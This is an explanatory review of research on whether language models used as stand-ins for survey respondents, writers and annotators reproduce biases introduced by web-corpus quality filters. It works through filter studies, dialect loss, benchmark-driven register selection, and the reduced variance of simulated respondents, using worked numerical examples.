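# Do language models that stand in for survey respondents, writers and annotators reproduce the biases of filtered training text?

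## What does it mean to simulate a respondent, a writer or an annotator?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. It learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Because many kinds of people wrote that text, social scientists and AI researchers began in the early 2020s to use these models in place of human participants to answer surveys, write as a particular person would, and label or grade text.

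The substitution only makes sense if the training text reflects the people being simulated. But developers train models on text that has passed a *corpus filter*, a rule or classifier that decides which documents to include, and real filters keep some registers more readily than others. (A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as news report, instructions or casual discussion.) A simulated public might therefore be more formal, more uniform or more skewed in opinion than the real one because of which documents the filter kept. Such a pattern is a *filter artefact*. Whether simulations contain filter artefacts is an empirical question, and it is difficult to answer because several other causes could produce the same patterns.

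### Three kinds of stand-in

A *simulated respondent* is a model that answers a survey as a described person would. The description is called the *persona prompt*, and it can be very short. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used a short excerpt of an interview transcript. An interviewer asks how the participant would describe themselves politically, the participant replies "I am a Democrat", the interviewer asks "How would you describe your household's financial situation?", and the text stops where the answer should begin. The model then continues the text, and might write "We're okay, but there's not much left at the end of the month" (an invented example). A second model matches the reply to one of the survey's four answer options. The researchers repeat this 100 times per question and count the answers. This differs from asking a model directly what share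 of Democrats would pick each option.

Persona prompts can also be very long. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a "digital twin" for each member of its survey panel who had taken a given poll. The twin's profile listed age, education, race, party, income, county, religious attendance and past votes, followed by 71 more variables from an earlier political survey. It ended with a short "expert reflection" in which another model described what the profile implied. The twin answered the poll one question at a time, in the same order and language as the panel member, and each answer was added to the prompt so that later answers could be consistent with it. Researchers call a set of such simulated respondents a *silicon sample*.

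A *simulated writer* produces open text. For example, a researcher might prompt a model with "You are a 58-year-old electrician from rural Ohio. Write a post for a local forum about the new parking charges" and get three paragraphs that open "Has anyone else seen what they want to charge on Main Street?" The researcher can study the post's spelling, sentence length and tone as well as its opinion, and a post can express the right opinion in a voice no electrician would use. Most silicon-sample research has dealt with survey answers; according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), nobody in that tradition had yet applied the method to literary or creative writing.

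A *simulated annotator* labels text, or chooses the better of two answers, in place of a human labeller. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built simulated annotators to replace the crowdworkers whose comparisons help to train AI assistants. In one example from their guideline for the human workers, the instruction is to paraphrase the question "What is the capital of France?" A response that asks for the name of the city that serves as France's capital is preferred to "The capital of France is Paris," which answers the question instead of paraphrasing it. A simulated annotator receives an instruction and two responses like these and returns a choice, in some versions as a data record with a one-line explanation and a true-or-false field for whether the first response won. ChatGPT sometimes returned "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences" although the prompt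 told it to choose.

That setup uses no personas. Dubois and colleagues got disagreement among their annotators by varying the model and the prompt (13 versions in all) and, when producing training data, by flipping a quarter of the choices at random. Whether such an annotator simulates anybody arguably depends on how its choices are used. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) adopts a distinction from a recent review between task agents, which do work on people's behalf, and silicon samples, whose answers researchers intend as support for conclusions about humans. An annotator that checks whether one sentence paraphrases another is a task agent. When researchers treat an annotator's choices as evidence of what people prefer, it stands in for a population, and it becomes important to know which one.

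### Why researchers do it

The main reasons to simulate people are to save money and time. Dubois and colleagues paid human annotators $0.25 per pair of responses, while a thousand simulated judgements cost $6, and they estimate that simulation is 45 to 50 times cheaper. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) notes that in theory a pollster can field an AI poll almost instantly, without assembling a representative sample of willing humans. Simulation can still be expensive, however. Pew ran one of its three replications on only 6,700 of 8,512 panelists because Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the twins, cost too much to run on all of them.

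Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, collect the more ambitious proposals for simulated respondents. These include gathering data on hard-to-reach groups such as elites and small minorities, answering questionnaires too long for a human to finish, and standing in for people from periods that left no survey data. A more modest use is to simulate a study before running it, to find out whether the task is confusing and which design looks most promising. According to *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), several companies now offer access to populations of synthetic respondents.

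Simulations of hard-to-reach groups are difficult to check because there is little human data to compare them with. Some people who rarely answer surveys presumably also write little that ends up on the public web, so the model may have the least training text from the groups researchers most want to simulate.

### The claim that started it

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its present form. It argued that a language model has many biases, rather than one as commonly thought, and that the right context selects among them. Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real participants in American political surveys, had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, complete the same tasks as those participants, and compared the results. They used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for the degree to which relationships between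 ideas, attitudes and social context in the model mirror those in human subgroups.

One of their tests comes close to simulated writing. A human survey had asked people for four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats, and GPT-3 produced lists from matching backstories. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 of these texts without knowing their origin. The judges took 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's for human work, a difference well within chance, but four words leave little room for a writer's register to show. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that in other tests the simulated answers tracked the real ones with tetrachoric correlations (a measure of association between yes-or-no variables) of 0.90 to 0.94.

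Argyle and colleagues knew that internet users are not a representative public, and they proposed a correction. Write V for a person's vote and B for their background. The overall vote is then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

The model's own mix of backgrounds, P(B), reflects whoever wrote its training text, so the researcher replaces it with backstories drawn from a nationally representative survey. This corrects P(B) but leaves P(V | B), the votes the model gives to people of a certain background, unchanged. The paper states that the method works as long as the model gets that conditional distribution right. If a filter has changed what the surviving text by older rural women looks like, for example, including the correct number of older rural women does not correct the votes the model gives them.

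The 2023 result was an early demonstration with one model in one domain. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) treats it as the field's optimistic reference point and lists the sceptical studies that soon followed. More recently, Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded from Pew's digital twins that surveys of simulated respondents estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

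### From web page to simulated answer

The developer of a language model starts with a web crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves copies of what it finds. These copies include spam, navigation menus and many duplicates, so the developer filters them. Some filters are simple rules, such as limits on document length. A *quality filter* scores each document for "quality", as the developer defines it, and removes those with low scores. The documents that remain, usually together with material from other sources, form the *pretraining corpus*.

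In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of this corpus. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" should get a high probability after "Can you come" and "bananas" a low one, while after "Can you eat" the order reverses. Over billions of small adjustments, training moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the corpus. The result is a *base model*, which will continue almost any text in the same manner.

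Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the version Dubois and colleagues describe, developers first fine-tune the model on example instructions with good answers. They then generate pairs of answers, have annotators pick the better one in each pair, and train the model to produce answers like those picked. The annotators may be simulated, in which case one model's preferences help shape the next model.

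Prompting comes last and only supplies text for the model to work from, leaving the model itself unchanged. A base model gets a passage to continue, such as the interrupted interview above, while a *post-trained model* gets an instruction. For the same survey question, Grief-Albert and colleagues told theirs to generate the response that a person with a given attribute would give.

### Four links and their rivals

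For a filter artefact to reach a simulated person, four things must all be true.

1. **The filter changes the mix of texts.** A filter can discard nine documents in ten and still leave the mix alone, provided it discards every register at the same rate.
2. **The model learns the changed mix.** Pretraining pushes in this direction, but no finite model matches every frequency in its corpus, and a small shift could disappear among its other errors.
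3. **Post-training does not erase it.** Fine-tuning on thousands of example answers might overwrite the habits of the corpus with those of the examples. The output could still be formal, but the filter would no longer be the reason.
4. **A persona prompt does not undo it.** Informal text may be scarce in the corpus and yet plentiful enough for the model to have learned it well, so that a prompt which calls for a casual post brings it out.

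Each step in the argument can fail separately, and the argument holds only if every step does. Showing that filters favour formal documents would therefore establish very little about silicon samples.

The reverse inference, that filtering made a silicon sample stiff and uniform, is no safer. A crawl can only collect what somebody published, so people who never post are missing before any filter runs. Post-training is another possible cause. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and got clearly different survey answers. Each pair starts from the same pretraining, so the corpus filter cannot explain the difference. Prompt format also matters, since several studies have found that reordering or relabelling the answer options changes what a model picks.

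Some errors may simply come from old training text. Among Pew's twins, approval of Donald Trump was 46% in both January and April 2026, while among the human panel it was 37% and then 34%. Nearly all of the error came from Republicans and those who lean Republican. In that group, 88% of the twins approved both times, compared with 72% and then 69% of the humans. Training text that ends too early could produce this error, and so could a model that exaggerates partisan loyalty. I know of no reason to attribute it to a quality filter.

 

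### A worked example of selection

Suppose people write 1,000 documents, 700 informal and 300 formal. A filter keeps 10% of the informal ones and 40% of the formal ones.

| Register | Written | Kept | In the corpus | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 700 | 10% | 70 | 37% |
| Formal | 300 | 40% | 120 | 63% |

The filter keeps formal documents at four times the rate of informal ones, which raises the odds of formal to informal from 3:7 to 12:7. Formal writing therefore goes from 30% of the text to 63%. Of the two keep rates, only their ratio affects the result.

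A model that fits this corpus perfectly will, without a prompt, produce a formal document 63% of the time. Pretraining is usually judged by how well the model predicts unseen text from the same corpus. By that measure, 63% is the best possible result, and a model that produced formal documents 30% of the time, as the writers do, would score worse. A larger model, or more text passed through the same filter, would only reproduce the 63% more exactly.

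Opinions can shift along with register even though the filter never looks at them. Say that 60% of the informal documents favour a rent cap, and 40% of the formal ones. Across everything people wrote, support is 54%. In the corpus it is 47%, and a majority has become a minority. (If support were the same in both registers, it would not move at all.)

A persona prompt may not help. If all 1,000 documents come from retired nurses, a prompt that asks for the view of a retired nurse still yields 47%, because the distortion is within the group. A prompt that asks for an informal post by a retired nurse yields 60%, which is correct for informal posts because the 70 that survive are, in this example, a fair sample of the original 700. To recover the original 54%, the researcher has to weight the two registers 70 to 30, and has to get those weights from a source other than the filtered corpus.

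The example also shows that selection doesn't always make people more alike. If formal documents score 1 and informal ones 0, the variance is 0.21 in the original text and 0.23 in the corpus, so the filter makes the mix slightly more even. A harsher filter that keeps only 2% of the informal documents makes the corpus 90% formal and lowers the variance to 0.09. A filter reduces variety only if it favours one kind of document strongly enough, and how strongly depends on the original mix.

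These figures all count documents, not people as a survey does. Someone who posts forty times a day appears forty times, someone who writes reports at work and jokes to friends appears in both rows of the table, and someone who publishes nothing appears in neither. A model trained on all 1,000 documents, with no filter, would therefore represent the writing accurately but could still misrepresent the people who wrote it.

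## What do corpus filters keep and discard?

The worked example assumed a filter that keeps formal documents at four times the rate of informal ones. In practice, developers build filters to remove spam, menus, pornography and gibberish, and any preference for a register or a group of authors is a side effect of the methods they use.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the FineWeb corpus from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages from blocklisted adult sites, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and pages that broke numerical rules about quality and repetition. This left about 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced the total to 20 trillion, and further rules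 reduced it to 15 trillion.

This openness is unusual. Penedo and colleagues call curation strategies closely guarded trade secrets, even for many models that anyone can download. Outside researchers can therefore study only open corpora and reconstructed filters, and what they find may not apply to commercial models such as the one behind Pew's digital twins.

### Rules and word lists

Hand-written rules look at the surface of a text. Several of FineWeb's come from an older corpus, C4, whose makers deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark and every document that contained a curly bracket. Curly brackets are a sign of computer code. Lines without closing punctuation are often menu items, but they also include forum replies such as "lol same here" and many lines of poetry. Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule alone removed around 30% of all tokens, compared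 with 2.8% for the curly-bracket rule. They eventually left the punctuation rule out, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which builds on their corpus. Other rules did better on their tests and removed less.

C4's makers also discarded any page that contained a word from a "bad words" list, whatever the context. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin: a sexual-vocabulary list from C4, a list of slurs, and two toxicity classifiers, which are models that learn from examples to recognise abusive text. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The slur list flagged slightly fewer of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones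 (5.7%). Because these rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show what share of all such mentions a corpus loses.

Toxicity classifiers can take context into account, but they make odd mistakes. One flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin off a wart to examine it. Two linguistics students who reviewed 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, though the sample was chosen to include many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), an earlier benchmark that also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, found the same trade-off: filters reduce harmful content, but they also make vulnerable groups scarcer in the data.

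All of this evidence concerns the people a text mentions. Anybody can write a sentence about a transgender woman, so filtering by a word list may change what a model learns about a group without changing how much of the group's own writing it is trained on. To find out whose writing filters remove, researchers need to know something about the writers.

### Quality as resemblance

A quality classifier starts from two piles of text. One is a reference corpus that the developer considers good, and the other is a random sample of the web. The developer trains the classifier to tell which pile a document came from, runs it over the whole crawl, and keeps the documents that look as if they belong in the reference pile. If the piles are the same size, the ideal score for a text *x* is

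$$P(\text{reference} \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two terms on the right are how common such text is in the reference corpus and on the web. Text that is nine times as common in the reference corpus scores 0.9, and text that is nine times as rare scores 0.1. Accuracy and clarity don't appear in the formula. A well-written letter to a friend will score badly if the reference corpus contains few letters to friends.

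The developers of GPT-3 used a classifier like this and sampled web pages according to their scores. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description and were the first to measure whose writing it favours. Their reference pile had 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 (a large collection of copyrighted e-books) and OpenWebText (web pages linked in popular Reddit posts), and the other pile had 240 million words of Common Crawl. The classifier weights each word or short sequence of words and combines the weights into a score between 0 and 1. It put 91.7% of unseen test text in the correct pile.

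### Student newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

To compare authors from many places using one general type of writing, the researchers collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high-school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's location to look up local wealth, education and population.

Subject matter affected scores most. Among 10,000 student opinion pieces, with length and pronouns held constant, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. An article about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using a first- or second-person pronoun lowered it by 5. The pronoun effect, which is the closest of these results to a measure of register, was small.

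The researchers then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and compared them with local conditions. Scores were higher where more adults had degrees, where homes cost more and where less of the county was rural. Larger schools and public schools also did better. Each effect is modest when the others are held constant. One extra percentage point of score corresponds to any of the following:

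- a 14-point rise in the share of the county that is urban;
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree;
- a doubling of home values;
- a quadrupling of the school's size.

The effects add up, however. One school might be in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000, and another in a wholly rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. The coefficients imply a gap of about 12 points between them. But all the local conditions together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor predictor of its newspaper's score. These figures also don't describe individual authors, since a poor student at a school in a rich area counts as coming from a rich area.

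To test whether the filter favors wealthier schools because their students write better, Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with three other standards of quality. The scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and were much more closely related to the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored very high, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored low. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored below prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and also below amateur fan fiction.

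These comparisons undermine the defence, at least for the kinds of quality they cover. An article from an unreliable outlet still resembles the news articles that were common in the reference text. But the study scored text without training a model on what the filter kept, so it supports only the first of the four links, that the filter changes the mix of texts. It also shows that the mix changes mainly in topic.

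### Websites that describe their makers

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader sample than school newspapers. It draws information about authors across the web from "about" pages, where website owners say who they are. The researchers collected 10.3 million sites with such pages and used software to extract each owner's interests, location and, for individuals, social roles such as "teacher" or "mother". They paired each "about" page with another page from the same site and ran ten filters on the second page.

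For most of the classifiers they asked what would happen if a developer kept only the top tenth of pages, and what would happen if a developer removed only the bottom tenth. If a role made no difference, about 10% of its pages would fall into each. The results for four classifiers, which differ only in their reference corpus, look like this:

| Reference corpus | Roles most often in the top tenth | Roles most often in the bottom tenth |
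|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | game developer 43%, game designer 39% | home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
| Wikipedia | laureate 35%, soprano 33% | wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

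The classifiers gave high scores to the pages of people who work in software when the reference corpus came from Reddit, and to opera singers' pages when it came from Wikipedia. All of these classifiers gave lower scores to pages linked to less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was weak. When Lucy and colleagues put topic, region, length and type of owner into one regression, many of the topics had stronger effects than any of the other variables, which agrees with the school newspaper results. Home inspectors' pages presumably score badly because few of the pages people share on Reddit or cite on Wikipedia are about inspecting homes.

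Hand-written rules also produced large differences. Rules from an earlier model called Gopher, which cover features such as word length, repetition and the presence of common English words, removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers but 16% of pages by counsellors. Many of the removed pages on shopping sites consisted of product names and specifications, and probably relied on pictures.

The regional differences came mostly from the filters meant to keep only English. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many foreign names. A country's scores were not significantly related to its gross domestic product, so wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern.

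The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations', which is the result hardest to reconcile with the idea that filters remove personal voices. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay editors, but organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Nearly all of the filters still kept individuals' pages more often when the topic was the same. Some personal writing did rank low, however, as three of the four classifiers in the table put 16% to 21% of pages from the cluster of sites about blogging in the bottom tenth. People who maintain a website with an "about" page are also an unusual group, and they may write more carefully than people who only post in comment threads.

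### The classifiers behind recent corpora

Since GPT-3, developers of open corpora have changed what they count as good text. Two classifiers are especially common.

Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb along with a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu. They had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate a sample of web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the ratings, because running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints the rating instructions, adding only a note about language. The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic. A page can get the second even if it has an "incoherent writing style", but the third requires key concepts relevant to school curricula, and the fifth is for pages perfectly suited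 to teaching in school. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages with at least 3 points, which is 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A threshold of 2 points would have kept 5.4 trillion. Either threshold would presumably exclude good writing that isn't educational, such as a funny and perceptive account of a bad date.

The other classifier comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024). It works like the GPT-3 filter but learns from very different examples of good text. Half of its 200,000 good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training AI assistants. The rest are questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its highest-voted answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples are mostly instructions and answers to questions, rather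 than encyclopaedia articles or books.

The artefacts to expect from a filter depend on its reference text. The GPT-3 filter favoured news. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the classifier trained on DCLM's reference text gave many well-formed, informative pages a score of zero, and may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. Filters also don't all favour formal text. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes the text that DCLM keeps as more diverse and conversational than FineWeb-Edu. OpenHermes, which is part of DCLM's reference text, is synthetic, so the classifier partly selects web pages that resemble an AI assistant's answers. A base model trained on such pages could sound like an assistant before any post-training, which makes the effects of filtering harder to separate from those of post-training.

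Developers combine these filters and vary how strictly they apply them. *IMU-1* (2026) runs the FineWeb-Edu classifier over text that has already passed DCLM's, with a stricter threshold in the later stage of training. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the FineWeb-Edu instructions to German web pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) uses a version of the DCLM classifier with an extremely low threshold, only to remove noise. Knowing which classifier filtered a corpus is therefore not enough to predict how skewed the corpus is.

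### Style, and text that a model has rewritten

In every comparison so far, the educational and casual pages differ in content as well as style, so a classifier that favours the educational ones might not respond to style at all. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the effect of style more directly in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model reword 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions.

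After rewording, the pages' mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two related classifiers rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. The reworded versions scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas. Most pages stayed on the same side of the threshold, but 6% crossed from rejection to acceptance (the paper's abstract gives about 7%). On 100 pages chosen for large differences between versions, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower than the kind of model that supplies the original ratings.

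This is the best evidence that style by itself affects what a filter keeps, but the language model may have improved the organisation of a page as well as its tone. The rating instructions mention disorganised writing, so part of the rise may be what the classifier's makers intended. The effect also seems small next to the effects of subject matter in the earlier studies, although the scales differ.

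Some developers now reword text. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that Maini and colleagues (2024) and Su and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia-style paraphrases to improve low-quality text that had already been filtered. *IMU-1* includes synthetic textbooks, which it also filters with the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

Unlike selection, rewriting can remove a style from the corpus while keeping the opinions expressed in it. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a model reword the 70 surviving informal documents as encyclopaedia entries. If the opinions are unchanged, support for the rent cap stays at 47%, but the whole corpus is now formal. A prompt for an informal post gave the correct 60% before the rewriting, but now there are no informal documents for the prompt to draw on. This is not strictly a filter artefact, since it comes from changing texts rather than choosing them, but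 a researcher who looked only at the simulated posts could not tell the difference.

### African American Language before and after filtering

Dialect is another way to check whose writing survives filtering. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language. This is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, in which "He be driving", for example, describes a habitual action. They used an automatic detector that estimates from a document's words how likely it is to be in this variety.

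Two of their comparisons come close to a before-and-after measurement. The detector found African American Language in 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop. C4 also exists in a version without the "bad words" list. Going by the document counts for both versions, the list removed 37% of the documents the detector marked as African American Language but only about 8% of all documents.

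The detector is unreliable, however. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23% of those with the detector's highest confidence scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A filter that removes keyword spam would therefore appear to remove dialect. The true drop could be smaller than thirtyfold, but the counts alone can't show how much smaller.

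Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters on web documents that the detector had assigned with high confidence to African American Language or to White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave higher scores to the mainstream texts. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference text, which is surprising if one thinks of Wikipedia as the standard of formal English. Among sources of African American Language, most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above song lyrics and tweets.

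Such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering. Even in RedPajama-v2, the least filtered corpus in the comparison, the detector found the variety in only 0.18% of documents. The texts that remain may also misrepresent how people talk. Of the texts in C4 that the native speakers agreed had features of the variety, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have a human author, and some came from companies' social media accounts. A persona prompt that asks for an African American speaker could therefore bring out a caricature, and a less strict filter would do little to correct it.

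### Why benchmark scores favour explanation

The classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both favour text that explains things, probably because developers choose filters by their effect on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. Penedo and colleagues compared versions of their corpus by training more than 70 small models and testing them on questions about school science, general knowledge and common sense. *Gaperon* (2025) likewise trained a model on each of four corpora and selected the two that gave the best results, one of them FineWeb-Edu. *SmolLM2* found that FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style benchmarks and DCLM on two tests of common sense, so it used a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

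Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, give some idea of which registers this procedure favours. They trained identical models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on a single register from HPLT v2, a web corpus in which an automatic classifier has labelled each document's register. To avoid bias from earlier cleaning, they used a version that had been deduplicated but not filtered with the usual quality rules. They trained each model on up to 100 billion tokens, then tested it on nine benchmarks like those Penedo and colleagues had used.

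Instructions, opinion, descriptions of things and people, and documents that mix instruction with information gave the best average scores. Discussion forums and transcribed speech did noticeably worse, and song lyrics and advertising were near the bottom. How-to pages were among the best, although they make up only 1.8% of the English data, according to *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025). A developer who tries many filters and keeps the one with the highest scores will therefore tend to choose one that favours instructional and informational prose, even without thinking about register. This is an inference, since Myntti and colleagues compared registers, not filters.

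Formal text did not consistently score higher on the benchmarks. News, which is among the most heavily edited text on the web, was one of the worst-scoring registers. Opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, was one of the best, and adding it to a mix of instructions and descriptions improved scores considerably. The unfiltered mix beat every individual register except the instructional-informational hybrid, so a filter that kept only one kind of text would usually lower scores. The best combinations of registers beat the unfiltered mix, and two of them also beat a model trained on FineWeb.

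Forum discussion and speech are the registers most at risk of being filtered out. When the researchers added them to the best combinations, benchmark scores fell significantly, though the added text also left less room for the registers that had been doing well. People talk to each other in these registers, so a model needs to have learned them to simulate a forum user. The benchmarks don't test that ability, so a developer could filter out most of this text without seeing any drop in the scores.

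## Do simulated survey respondents vary as much as real ones?

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that most checks on simulated respondents compare one survey question at a time. Simulated respondents can pass such a check and still match real ones poorly, because a survey also records how people differ and how each person's opinions relate to one another.

### Four kinds of error

A simulated public can be wrong about any of the following:

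- the average answer to a question;
- the spread of answers within a group, such as the supporters of one party;
- the gap between groups;
- the correlation between a person's answers to different questions.

Suppose eight people, four from each of two parties, rate their support for stricter gun laws and for more spending on buses, both from 0 to 10. Each pair of numbers below is one person's answers.

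| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | (4, 4) (4, 8) (8, 4) (8, 8) | (2, 2) (2, 6) (6, 2) (6, 6) |
| Simulated | (6, 6) (6, 8) (8, 6) (8, 8) | (2, 2) (2, 4) (4, 2) (4, 4) |

On either question, both publics give two 2s, two 4s, two 6s and two 8s. A pollster who published only the overall results would see no difference at all. The other statistics are very different:

| | Real | Simulated |
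|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 5 | 5 |
| Variance within each party | 4 | 1 |
| Gap between the parties | 2 | 4 |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The total variance is the variance within the parties plus the variance of the party averages. That is 4 + 1 = 5 for the real people and 1 + 4 = 5 for the simulated ones, so party explains 20% of the variance among the real people and 80% among the simulated ones.

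Researchers often summarise the spread with a *variance ratio*, the variance of the simulated answers divided by the variance of the human answers to the same question. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers are too alike. In this example the ratio is exactly 1 for the whole public but 0.25 within each party, so simulated answers can match the overall human variance and still vary too little within groups.

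### Averages do better than spread

When a simulation matches a published survey, the model may have learned the results in training. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering their predictions before the human answers existed. They used the Baltimore Area Survey, which questions a new sample of residents each year. For each of the 1,271 people who answered in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a demographic profile and that person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions from the 2026 survey that had not been asked in 2025. In 2026, 1,161 residents answered the survey.

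The predicted averages were fairly accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, half of them were within about 0.06 of the human average. The predicted and human averages had a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 means they put the questions in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

The simulated respondents varied less than the humans, with a mean variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. On 20 of the 22 questions, the two distributions of answers differed by more than chance would explain. Simulated respondents tended to choose the same option: 85% said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of the humans, and all of them answered "Never" to a question about cycling. The simulation was also poor at predicting which questions would divide people most. When the questions were ranked by variance, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.92 between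 two random halves of the human sample.

Bafna and colleagues also compared groups and found that the simulation was good at predicting which questions would separate city residents from county residents and Black residents from White residents, and in which direction, but much worse at predicting how large the differences would be. It failed to rank the differences between conservatives and liberals (a correlation of 0.08), but this was a hard test because the two groups hardly differed on questions about windows and local shops. Even the rankings from two halves of the human sample had a correlation of only 0.35.

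Simulated respondents can vary less than real ones even when the model has detailed information about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin from a real person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both. Their 19 preregistered studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than the humans' for 154 of these outcomes. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts averaged only 0.20.

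Their comparison with simpler personas suggests where the twins' answers came from. Peng and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between a full twin's answer and three others:

| Compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| A persona with only the person's demographics | 0.13 |
| A persona with no personal information | 0.18 |
| The actual person | 0.25 |

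The twins therefore resembled a generic member of the person's demographic group much more than they resembled the person. The extra answers had some effect, since personas given only demographics had a lower correlation with the humans, 0.15. But on a distance-based measure, the full twins were no more accurate than the demographics-only personas, and only slightly more accurate than a persona given no information.

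### Why accurate guesses make a uniform public

Some of this sameness would appear even with a perfect model. Suppose 70% of a party's supporters favour a tax, and nothing in their profiles distinguishes them from the other 30%. The best guess for every supporter is "in favour", so a researcher who collects these guesses gets unanimous support for the tax.

On a numerical scale, the guess with the smallest squared error is the average among people with the same profile. If *X* is the answer and *Z* the profile, then

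$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[X \mid Z]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Z)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the best guesses, and the second is the variation among people with the same profile. Best guesses have only the first kind of variance, so if profiles explain a fifth of the variance in people's answers, perfect guesses will have a variance ratio of 0.2.

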